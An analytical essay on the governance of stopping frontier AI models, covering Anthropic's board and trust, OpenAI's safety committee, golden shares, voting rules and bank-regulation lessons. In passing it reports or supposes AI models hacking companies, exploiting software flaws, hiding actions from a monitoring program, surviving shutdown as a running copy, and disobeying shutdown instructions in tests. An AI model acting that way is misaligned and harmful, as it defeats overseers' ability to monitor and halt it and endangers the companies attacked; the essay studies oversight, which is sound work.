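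Early signs in training led Anthropic to expect that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to the model's system card, the technical report published with it, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's internal systems before letting staff use it widely, a precaution it had not taken before. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

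On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners, to find and repair such flaws. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

The direct cost was small for a company of Anthropic's size. StartupIntros (2026) reported that more than 40 organisations received access and that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits. Even if the credits cost Anthropic their full face value, they would equal about 13 hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

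The lost sales are harder to estimate. Anthropic first sold a model of this class to the general public on 9 June, when it released Fable 5, nine weeks after announcing the restriction. If an earlier release would have brought in an extra $20 million a day, the delay cost about $1.3 billion. The true figure depends partly on how scarce computing capacity was. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the main cost for large computing companies is giving up other uses of their machines. Anthropic could use any capacity not taken up by Mythos Preview to serve customers of its other models, so it lost only the difference in sales between the two uses.

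The restriction probably helped the company as well. It advertised the model's abilities, gave Anthropic a reason to work closely with large customers and reduced the risk that criminals would use its newest model in a major attack. It also gave engineers time to build the safeguards later put around Fable 5. Fortune (2026) noted that the public release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. The company may have timed the release to impress investors, or it may have just finished the safeguards.

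The restraint may still have been sincere, but it cost Anthropic fairly little and brought some benefits, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a stop threatened a large part of its revenue. Anthropic also held back a public release of Mythos Preview without stopping the model, which it kept using internally, and it went on to develop a more capable successor. In June, the company reportedly refused a request from officials to withdraw Fable 5, which was already on sale.

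There is also no sign that Anthropic's directors made the April decision. In its account of the release process, the company wrote "we decided" and did not mention the board.

No case has turned up in which a frontier lab's board itself halted a training run or withdrew a model, though one may have gone unreported. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. A director's quiet objection might also lead executives to delay a model without a formal vote. Still, people who expect a board to stop a dangerous model are relying on its legal powers and stated intentions, without a known example.

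### What a stop would cost the company

Sharma suggested that before every launch, a board should ask its finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay. At the third-quarter rate, 90 days without any revenue would cost Anthropic about $16.7 billion, and stopping one model would cost only part of that. Mowshowitz estimated that the company had $131 billion before its share sale, so it could survive the delay.

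Anthropic's long-term computing commitments are a bigger obstacle. At roughly $800 billion, they equal nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more outside money. Its directors might therefore accept three months of lost sales but fear a pause that made customers and lenders doubt the company's growth. Anthropic also expects to owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion every 90 days, whether or not a model is running, once SpaceX has delivered all the computing capacity it has promised.

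Shares give many people around a board a personal reason to resist a stop. Sutskever, who no longer works at OpenAI, estimated his stake in it at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). If a stop cut the share price by a tenth, someone with that stake would lose $700 million. Under the Delaware Code, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balancing duty, so a director with a large stake could vote against a stop and still count as disinterested.

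Public shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic, but they can push down its share price by selling. A lower price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares, which could provoke a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's directors.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A shareholder would find it hard to claim later that nobody had mentioned the possibility of a stop. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public duties. Anyone who paid less for that reason has already received some compensation for the risk.

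Competition weakens the case for stopping a model, even for directors who care mainly about safety. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argued that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic achieves little if companies such as Google race ahead, and that more commercial rivals can attract a cautious lab's investors and engineers. Within days of the OpenAI board firing Sam Altman in 2023, Salesforce's chief executive offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and OpenAI customers approached Anthropic and other competitors. A lab that stops a model can expect to lose business, even to companies that share its safety concerns.

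### Why a board might stop a model anyway

A board can hear about a danger before any outsider. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it publicly. Directors who learned of a serious fault during such a period could stop the model while few people depended on it, and might never have to explain the decision to customers.

But directors learn of problems early only if someone tells them. After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and added board committees, which could help bad news reach directors without going through the chief executive. Even a candid executive may pass on a mistaken assessment. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admitted that it had found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and that its assessments increasingly relied on subjective judgment.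 A board would do better to hire its own testers than to depend on management's summary.

Liability gives directors another reason to stop a dangerous model. A company that knowingly left one running could lose all its assets in lawsuits, though this deters it less if the harm would far exceed those assets. The directors themselves face less risk than the company because the law protects their informed decisions.

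A private board might also stop a model to protect the company's reputation. Customers who use a model to write software or handle medical records want it to behave predictably, and a serious accident could drive them away for good. But they also want uninterrupted service. A short, well-explained stop with a working replacement might reassure them, while a sudden stop without one could hurt the company's reputation as much as the fault that prompted it.

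The prospect of government action makes a voluntary stop cheaper, but only if directors believe officials will act. If they expect officials to force a model offline within days, withdrawing it themselves loses the company only a few days of revenue. They may also get better terms if they offer to bring the model back with new safeguards before an order strengthens the government's position.

Sharma proposed that boards decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence justifies it and what has to change before work resumes. They should also set aside enough money to sustain a pause and check how a delay would affect executives' pay. Anyone who overrides a pause, including the chief executive, should have to record the reasons before the release. These rules would make it easier for directors to stop a release, but the directors could also change the rules.

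## Can an independent trust make stopping more credible?

An independent trust could give the power to stop a model to people who own no shares in the company but work closely enough with it to hear about a danger early. Anthropic set up such a body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. The trust chooses most of the company's directors but generally cannot order a stop itself. At OpenAI, by contrast, a committee of the nonprofit foundation can halt a release directly.

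### Control without a share of the profits

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. If stopping a model cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion, or $400 million after giving away 80% of the shares, as all seven have pledged to do. A trustee would lose nothing because the trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when it announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them.

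Many governments use a similar arrangement to control inflation. A minister who has promised stable prices may want lower interest rates before an election, so the government leaves rates to central bankers who don't face voters. Likewise, if a company has promised to stop a dangerous model, a trust could keep that promise when the company's executives come under pressure to break it.

Bernanke was in a much stronger position at the Federal Reserve, though. Its governors vote on interest rates themselves, serve terms of up to 14 years and employ hundreds of economists. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose the directors who decide whether to stop a model.

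Having no money at stake also doesn't give a trustee a reason to act. Trustees lose almost nothing from a stop and bear almost none of the harm from a disaster, so they may care most about their reputations. A nervous trustee might want to stop a model at the first sign of trouble, since other people would bear the losses. Another might avoid a fight with the company, expecting the public to blame the directors if anything went wrong.

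A trust that chooses directors may also be able to improve testing. In the worked example, a trust that can only stop models gives the lab no reason to test harder, and the average loss is 5.6 per run. Directors chosen by the trust can order extra tests, pay for them with company money and judge whether the staff did them properly. If the staff comply and the directors stop the model whenever the tests detect a danger, the average loss falls to 1.8.

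This depends on the directors hearing the results. If they learn of only a fraction *r* of the dangers detected, the loss is 1 + 8 × (1 − 0.9*r*), or 9 − 7.2*r*. The directors do better than a fully informed government that pays no compensation only if *r* is above about 0.47.

### What Anthropic's trust controls

The trust elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors through a single Class T share. The founders control the other three seats through a single Class F share, which keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many new shares the company issues.

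The founders can use that majority only if most of them agree. Otherwise, Lichtenberg reports, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can't overrule the chief executive on a release or instruct an engineer to switch off a model, but they can advise the company and replace directors who ignore the advice.

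Anthropic's safety policy requires approval from both the trustees and the board in one case, when a risk report relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' models. But the board can change that policy after consulting the trustees.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of some major actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that the charter in force before the share offering required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trust's directors could then try to prevent the transfer. An ordinary release probably doesn't count as transferring a model, because customers never receive the weights. The requirement therefore helps the trustees keep a model within Anthropic, but they may get no notice of a dangerous release.

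The trustees aren't completely free to choose directors either. Sharma noted that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the board's nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules would normally require an independent committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of the board. This exemption has made it easier for a founder to influence who becomes a director.

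### A majority with an empty seat

The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, judged that this only partly fulfilled Anthropic's promise that the trust would elect most of the board.

The trust's directors soon lost their majority on the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. The trust had chosen three of the six directors in place on that date: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected.

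As loops explained, the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a model and the other three had voted against, Amodei could have kept it running. This arrangement was in place during the June dispute over Fable 5, and again in July when Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies.

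The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. A careful search for a director may take months, but a trust that might have to stop a model at short notice needs a replacement ready.

Even with a full set of four directors, the trust would not control four votes, because directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgment. A trustee who disagrees with them can threaten to remove them but can't vote in their place.

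### Who can change or remove the trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders couldn't judge the trust's independence without knowing how large the majority had to be. If a few big investors were enough, the trust could keep its powers only while those investors accepted its decisions.

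Press reports have since put the threshold at 85% of shareholder votes. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards it, they need about 70% of the other shareholders' votes (34.9 of the remaining 49.9 points). The other shareholders could not reach 85% without the founders.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the founders would need the employees' help instead. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned a class of employee shares, Class E, that would break ties on some corporate issues. The prospectus excludes the co-founders from that class and limits its votes to certain matters.

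On either account, the trust is well protected against outside investors but much less so against the people who run the company. The staff's attitude could be decisive. In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave, without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have votes. They could protect the trustees after an unpopular stop if they cared most about safety, or help the founders weaken the trust if they cared most about the value of their shares.

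Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They could still legally stop a model, but would no longer answer to a financially disinterested body if they didn't.

### From a warning to a shutdown

Suppose that a safety researcher at Anthropic discovers that a model already on sale sometimes hides its actions from a monitoring program. A stop would have to pass through several hands:

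| Stage | What has to happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | The researcher convinces the safety team's managers that the finding is serious | The managers find the evidence too weak and ask for more tests |
| 2. Executive review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model can stay on sale | They accept the risk and don't tell the board |
| 3. Board committee | Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the safety and risk committee, examine the evidence | They see only a summary that plays down the danger |
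| 4. Board vote | A majority of directors votes to withdraw the model | A seat is empty, or one of the trust's directors sides with the chief executive |
| 5. Trust | If the board refuses, the trustees replace directors | The trustees don't know about the danger, disagree, or have no candidates ready |
| 6. Order | The chief executive passes on the board's order | The chief executive refuses, or the staff threaten to resign |
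| 7. Shutdown | Engineers and cloud hosts end every running copy | A copy keeps running on a host's machines or inside the company |
| 8. Aftermath | The directors keep the model off until someone fixes the fault | Founders and employees weaken the trust, or the board gives in to lost revenue |

The trustees don't need to step in if the executives or directors act promptly. Their power matters most when the board refuses to stop the model, but that is also when it takes longest to use. Suppose the trustees need two days to learn of the refusal, five to agree on a response and another week to find directors willing to take the job. The model would keep running for two weeks after the board's vote, far longer than the government needed to get Fable 5 offline.

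The trustees' power to replace directors might influence the board even if they never used it. A director might vote to stop selling a dangerous model if he expected to lose his seat for keeping it on sale. But he would also have to expect the trustees to find out, and the executives control most of the information the trustees receive. A guaranteed right for safety researchers to warn the trustees directly would therefore strengthen the trust more than another formal power over the board.

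The directors would also face pressure that the trustees don't. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 1.8 times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Losing access to funding is less costly than losing the same amount of money, but directors who feared missing a target would have a reason to bring the model back early.

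Nobody has shown that the trustees ever held a model back. When Anthropic explained its April decision to restrict Mythos Preview, it did not say whether the trustees took part. The company announced the restriction a week before directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board, so the trustees could not have forced the decision through that majority.

The trustees may still have given advice that changed the outcome. A trustee's or executive's later recollection would be weak evidence of this, because both would like the trust to appear influential. Minutes showing that the company had planned a wider release until the trustees objected would be much stronger evidence.

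### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release without first replacing the board.

The committee got this power partly because OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both supervise charities and could have challenged the reorganisation. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware declined to object after OpenAI accepted conditions, and Rob Bonta of California obtained commitments in a separate memorandum.

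The Delaware conditions address several weaknesses in Anthropic's arrangement:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not weigh the shareholders' financial interests against it, as Anthropic's directors must.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any safety information the committee requests.
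- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the reorganisation. A chair with that background can question a test result directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would probably need an expert to interpret it.

The committee is less independent than these rules suggest. Delaware required only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The rest can serve on both boards, so some of them may be checking a company they also run.

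The foundation has a financial interest too. OpenAI valued the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the company reorganised. If stopping a model cut that value by a tenth, the foundation would have about $13 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors wouldn't receive the money themselves, but they might think of the patients or researchers it could have helped.

The committee's clearest power is over releases, but one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased OpenAI prototype. The committee could argue that its right to require protective measures extends to internal tests, but the Delaware conditions mention only a halt to releases. A committee responsible for stopping models should also have explicit power over training and internal use.

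OpenAI's mission also includes a promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Delaware conditions preserve this promise. But OpenAI's leaders would have to decide that a rival was both ahead of them and trustworthy, and their company might have lost a great deal of money by the time they agreed.

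State attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's arrangement by taking the foundation's directors to court if they neglect its mission. Legal action would be far too slow for an emergency, and an attorney general might have political reasons to favour or attack the company. But the threat of it could still discourage OpenAI from quietly weakening the committee after an expensive stop.

### What would a golden share add?

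A golden share is a single share that lets its holder, usually a government, veto certain decisions by a company, though the holder may choose not to use the veto. The British government kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s, including the carmaker Jaguar. When Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, ministers gave up their veto and let the sale go ahead.

The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for about $14.9 billion. The share pays no profits, but it lets the president, or someone he designates, veto specific decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad and closing certain plants. The government can also appoint one director.

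Officials used the share to keep a plant running. In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which employed about 800 people. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive to say that Trump would use his powers under the share to prevent this. The company reversed its decision.

A government with the same veto over an AI lab could stop the lab from withdrawing a model. Officials might have a good reason, such as giving hospitals time to switch to a backup. But a government that relied on the model for military work, as the Pentagon did on Claude, could also veto a necessary shutdown. The veto would therefore weaken the directors' power to stop a model when the government depended on it most.

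A veto over restarting would do more for safety. The company in the earlier example stops a model when the chance of a disaster is above 33%, although the right threshold for society as a whole is 1%. If it stopped a model and new tests then put the chance at 10%, it would want to switch the model back on, despite an expected harm of $100 billion. A veto holder who counted everyone's losses would keep the model off.

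The same holder could do nothing about a model already running at a 10% risk, because the company wouldn't need permission to continue. Legislators or charter drafters could change this by making permission to run a model expire every 90 days. The holder could then stop the model by refusing to renew permission. But if a danger appeared at a random time, the holder would have to wait an average of 45 days for the next renewal, unless it also had an emergency power.

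Any veto holder can demand favours in return for consent, another form of hold-up. A government might ask for a new factory, cheaper access or looser limits on military use. Trustees with no shares and a narrow purpose have less to ask for, so a restart veto may be safer with them. Anthropic could attach this veto to the trust's Class T share. The trustees would then make some stop decisions themselves, and would need their own source of technical advice to make them well.

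### Are trustees the right people to decide?

Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its share-offering documents in late October 2026. Until then, critics could reasonably object that nobody outside the company knew the trust's rules. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described an opaque trust with undisclosed terms.

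Few parties can enforce the trust agreement. Anthropic set up the trust as a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a mission instead of benefiting named people, so it has no ordinary beneficiary who could sue. Sharma found that the trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can enforce the agreement. Other shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit.

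Few investors could afford a stake large enough to enforce the agreement. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares in total. If two-thirds of them carried votes, a group would need about 1.1 billion shares, worth roughly $94 billion at the offering price. That is about as many shares as Anthropic sold in the whole offering. A member of the public who thought the trustees were ignoring a dangerous model would have no way to enforce the agreement.

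Critics also dislike how trustees choose their successors. The existing trustees appoint new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company could steer them away from candidates it would find difficult. One-year terms add to the problem, since a trustee who keeps pressing an unpopular warning may not get another term. By late October, two of the four serving trustees had joined since June and the fifth seat was empty. New trustees may ask fresh questions, but they need time to learn how the company works.

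Investors would probably choose trustees who protected their shares, and a president might choose political allies. Letting trustees choose their own successors avoids both problems, but a complacent group could then replace itself with similar people. Longer terms and a published reason for every departure would make it harder for the company or the other trustees to quietly remove a trustee who challenges them.

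Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs teaches at Harvard and advises the government on security. They and Bernanke have experience of public institutions and of making decisions in a crisis. None of them is mainly an AI safety researcher, and all have other commitments.

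A trustee doesn't need to know how to train a model to choose capable directors. But if those directors say a model is safe and a researcher says it isn't, the trustees would have to judge the disagreement or find someone who could. A budget for independent testers would help them more than another distinguished trustee, because the testers could examine the model without going through the executives.

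The trustees do have a way to criticise a release in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary by the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. But an annual report is of little use for warning the public in an emergency, and the company publishes it. Trustees could put more pressure on directors who refused to act if they had the right to issue a statement at any time.

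The hardest objection to answer is that nobody elected the trustees. If they had Anthropic withdraw a model that schools and hospitals relied on, the people affected could not vote them out. Returning the decision to Anthropic's directors and founders wouldn't solve this, because they have no public mandate either. The trustees also control only one company, while a government can bind every company. Still, a few private citizens have a much better claim to stop a model for two weeks while experts examine it than to withhold it for years, which would give elected officials time to decide.

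## How should the power be divided among several holders?

The power over a model consists of several rights that can go to different holders. For example, one body could have the right to stop a model for two weeks, and another could decide whether it stays off for years. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warned that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when using them is justified. The answers may differ from one right to another.

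### Five rights

| Right | What a mistaken use costs | Who suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model for a short time | Days of lost service | Any one of several holders, such as a government, a board or a trust |
| Keep it stopped | Months of lost service and revenue | Two holders who agree, after experts have examined the model |
| Restart it | Possibly a disaster | The company applies, and a holder with no share in the revenue decides |
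| Order retraining | Wasted work, and perhaps new faults | The board gives the order, and an outside holder sets the tests the new version must pass |
| Delete the weights | The model, permanently, and evidence about what went wrong | All the holders together |

Several holders could each have the power to order the initial stop, because speed matters most then and people can quickly undo a mistaken stop. Keeping a model off for months is far more disruptive, but it leaves time to gather evidence and seek wider agreement.

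The holder of a veto over restarting a model could use it to demand favours. Drafters could limit this by setting a deadline and requiring written reasons. A court could order the restart if the holder could not name a test that the model still failed.

Outsiders can say what a retrained model must no longer do and have someone check that it doesn't, even though they can't closely supervise the engineers who retrain it.

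Deletion needs the widest agreement because nobody can reverse it. The best argument for deletion is that someone might steal the stored weights, but the holders could remove most of that risk by erasing surplus copies and keeping one offline. If all the holders have to agree, they will sometimes keep weights they should delete. That does little harm while the model is off and the remaining copy is secure.

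Dividing the power also leaves some actions unassigned. For example, slowing a model down or replacing it with last month's version is not clearly a stop or a retraining order. The company that owns the weights will hold any unassigned powers unless the drafters give them to someone else.

### How many holders should have to agree?

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' errors. People who screen projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one member's approval is enough. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

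Committees lie between the two. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them vote for it. Here the "project" is an order to stop a model. If each holder votes to stop with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

*chance of a stop = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ*

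where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders out of *n*.

Suppose each of three holders independently recognises a real danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm over a safe model 5% of the time. If any one of them can stop a model, a dangerous one keeps running only when all three miss the danger. That happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time, so they stop 93.6% of dangerous models. But they also stop 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of safe models, because one false alarm is enough to stop a model.

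The table also gives the average loss per run, using the figures from the worked example. In that example, one model in ten is dangerous, running a dangerous model loses 80, and stopping a safe one loses 20. The average leaves out the cost of testing.

| Who can stop a model | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder, with no others | 60% | 5% | 4.1 |
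| Any one of three | 93.6% | 14.3% | 3.1 |
| Any two of three | 64.8% | 0.7% | 2.9 |
| All three together | 21.6% | About 0.01% | 6.3 |

Requiring all three holders to agree is clearly the worst rule here, because it leaves nearly four in five dangerous models running. The choice between requiring one vote and two is close. Two is better if the loss from running a dangerous model is 80, as assumed here, but one would be better if the loss were more than about 85.

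Sah and Stiglitz's model explains why the result is so close. Most AI models in the example are safe, so stopping them at random would do more harm than good, which favours requiring more votes to stop one. But the holders miss dangers much more often than they raise false alarms, which favours requiring fewer. Sah and Stiglitz proved that when both considerations favour fewer votes, the best rule never requires more than a simple majority.

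Making the initial stop short changes the balance. Suppose a brief stop of a safe model causes a loss of 2 instead of 20. Any one holder can order the stop, and experts then examine the model. With the experts' findings, each holder recognises 90% of dangers and still raises false alarms 5% of the time. Keeping the model off after the examination requires two holders to agree.

In this arrangement, the holders stop 93.6% of dangerous models and then keep 97.2% of those off, which is 91% of all dangerous models. They keep only about one in a thousand safe models off for long. The average loss is about 1.0, roughly a third of the loss under the best single vote.

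Nearly all of that gain depends on the examination. If the experts learned nothing and the holders voted as before, only 64.8% of dangerous models would stay off. The calculation also assumes that the holders judge the new evidence with an open mind, but a holder who ordered the stop may want to defend that decision.

Holders should also look at the evidence at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz noted that a committee whose members evaluate a project simultaneously decides with less delay than a hierarchy, where each level waits for the one below. A warning about a model should therefore go to all three holders at once instead of passing from engineers to executives to the board to the trust.

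The theory assumes that the members want the same thing and differ only in judgment. A board might see the danger and still vote against a stop to avoid losing revenue. A government that wanted looser limits on military use might vote to stop a model it believed to be safe, and under the any-one rule its vote alone would be enough.

The theory also treats error rates as fixed, but a holder who knows that two others are watching may look less carefully. If each holder's chance of recognising a danger fell from 60% to 40%, the any-one rule would catch 78.4% of dangers instead of 93.6%.

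### When every holder reads the same report

The gains from adding holders disappear if all three simply follow the lab's report. Suppose the report identifies 60% of dangerous models and wrongly describes 5% of safe models as dangerous. All three holders then make the same mistakes, so the number of votes required makes no difference. The table shows the share of dangerous models stopped, followed by the share of safe models stopped.

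| Votes needed | Separate evidence | Same report half the time | Same report every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 93.6% / 14.3% | 76.8% / 9.6% | 60% / 5% |
| Two of three | 64.8% / 0.7% | 62.4% / 2.9% | 60% / 5% |
| All three | 21.6% / 0.01% | 40.8% / 2.5% | 60% / 5% |

When holders rely on the same evidence, their agreement can look more convincing than it is. If three holders all vote to stop a model, the chance that it is dangerous is about 99.5% if each has separate evidence, but only 57% if they all base their votes on the same report. A lab that leaves a danger out of a shared report also misleads every holder.

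Holders can depend on each other in less obvious ways. Anthropic's trust chooses a majority of the company's directors, so the trust and the board may have the same blind spots even if they receive different documents.

Outside evaluators could supply separate evidence. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed in September that labs accept embedded evaluators and coordinate checkpoints on their models' capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. But if all the holders rely on the same evaluators, they will share the evaluators' mistakes. Separate teams would reduce that risk, though they would cost more and compete for the few qualified people.

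The law could also give holders information sooner. Tom's Hardware reported that the AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, which would be too long in many emergencies.

### How bank regulators combine rules and judgment

US bank regulators have often had the power to stop something but hesitated to use it. During the 1980s and early 1990s, more than 1,600 banks closed or needed help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. The FDIC estimates that resolving a separate crisis among savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, cost $160.1 billion.

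Regulators had often known about the problems. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Capital is roughly a bank's assets minus its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. In about half the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion but preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO concluded that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and proposed a "tripwire" system that would force them to act.

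One explanation for the delays, from the economist Edward Kane, is that closing a bank makes its supervisors look as if they have failed. Congress responded to the delays in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action, which, according to Economic Commentary (1992), forces regulators to intervene earlier and more vigorously.

The rule sorts banks into five categories by capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) listed the thresholds below for one of several measures.

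| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | The bank may not pay out so much that it becomes undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | The same limit on payouts |
| Undercapitalised | Less than 4% | The bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and its growth is restricted |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Less than 3% | Regulators must take at least one further step, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss directors |
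| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators generally have 90 days to place the bank in receivership |

The U.S. rule on undercapitalised banks gives regulators more freedom to be strict than to be lenient. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a regulator that finds a bank unsafe for reasons other than capital can treat it more severely than its capital category requires, after giving it a chance to be heard. To keep a critically undercapitalised bank open beyond 90 days, the regulator needs the FDIC's agreement and must document its reasons. That permission lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new decision. After about 270 days the conditions become stricter, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC must both certify that the bank is viable.

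Congress thus let the agency that pays for a delay veto it. The FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a history of the period, explains that loyalty or concern for the local economy might lead the agency that licensed a bank to put off closing it, while the insurer bore the extra cost. Who held the power also seemed to matter. In the six states with the most closures between 1980 and 1992, the federal agency that licenses national banks closed 38% of its failed banks later than the 1991 rule would have allowed. State authorities closed 17% of theirs late, partly because most had more flexible legal grounds for acting.

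The benefits of the rule itself are harder to find. The FDIC estimated that if regulators had applied it from 1980 to 1992, they might have closed 343 failed banks earlier, saving about $825 million, or 2% of the cost of all bank failures in that period. They might also have needlessly closed 143 banks that survived, although many of those could probably have raised capital in time to stay open.

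The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the rule's first serious test. GAO found that 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without first entering those categories. After controlling for the banks' condition, losses at failed banks that had gone through the process were lower by 1 to 3 percentage points of assets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

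This comparison probably misses part of the benefit, because it covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. The comparison leaves out any bank that survived because of that extra capital.

The main weakness was that the trigger was a fall in capital, which usually comes well after bad loans and poor management show up. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year. Regulators had the discretion to act during that time but often did nothing until the final days.

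The same thing happened in 2023. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that regulators had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, but did not escalate their response in time to prevent either failure. The two failures may cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion. GAO asked Congress to consider adding triggers that don't depend on capital, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

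A good trigger would be even harder to write into an AI law, because no single number measures a model's danger the way capital measures a bank's cushion against losses. The law could use checkable events, such as a model disobeying a shutdown instruction during a test, but these would miss some dangers, so holders would still need discretion to act earlier.

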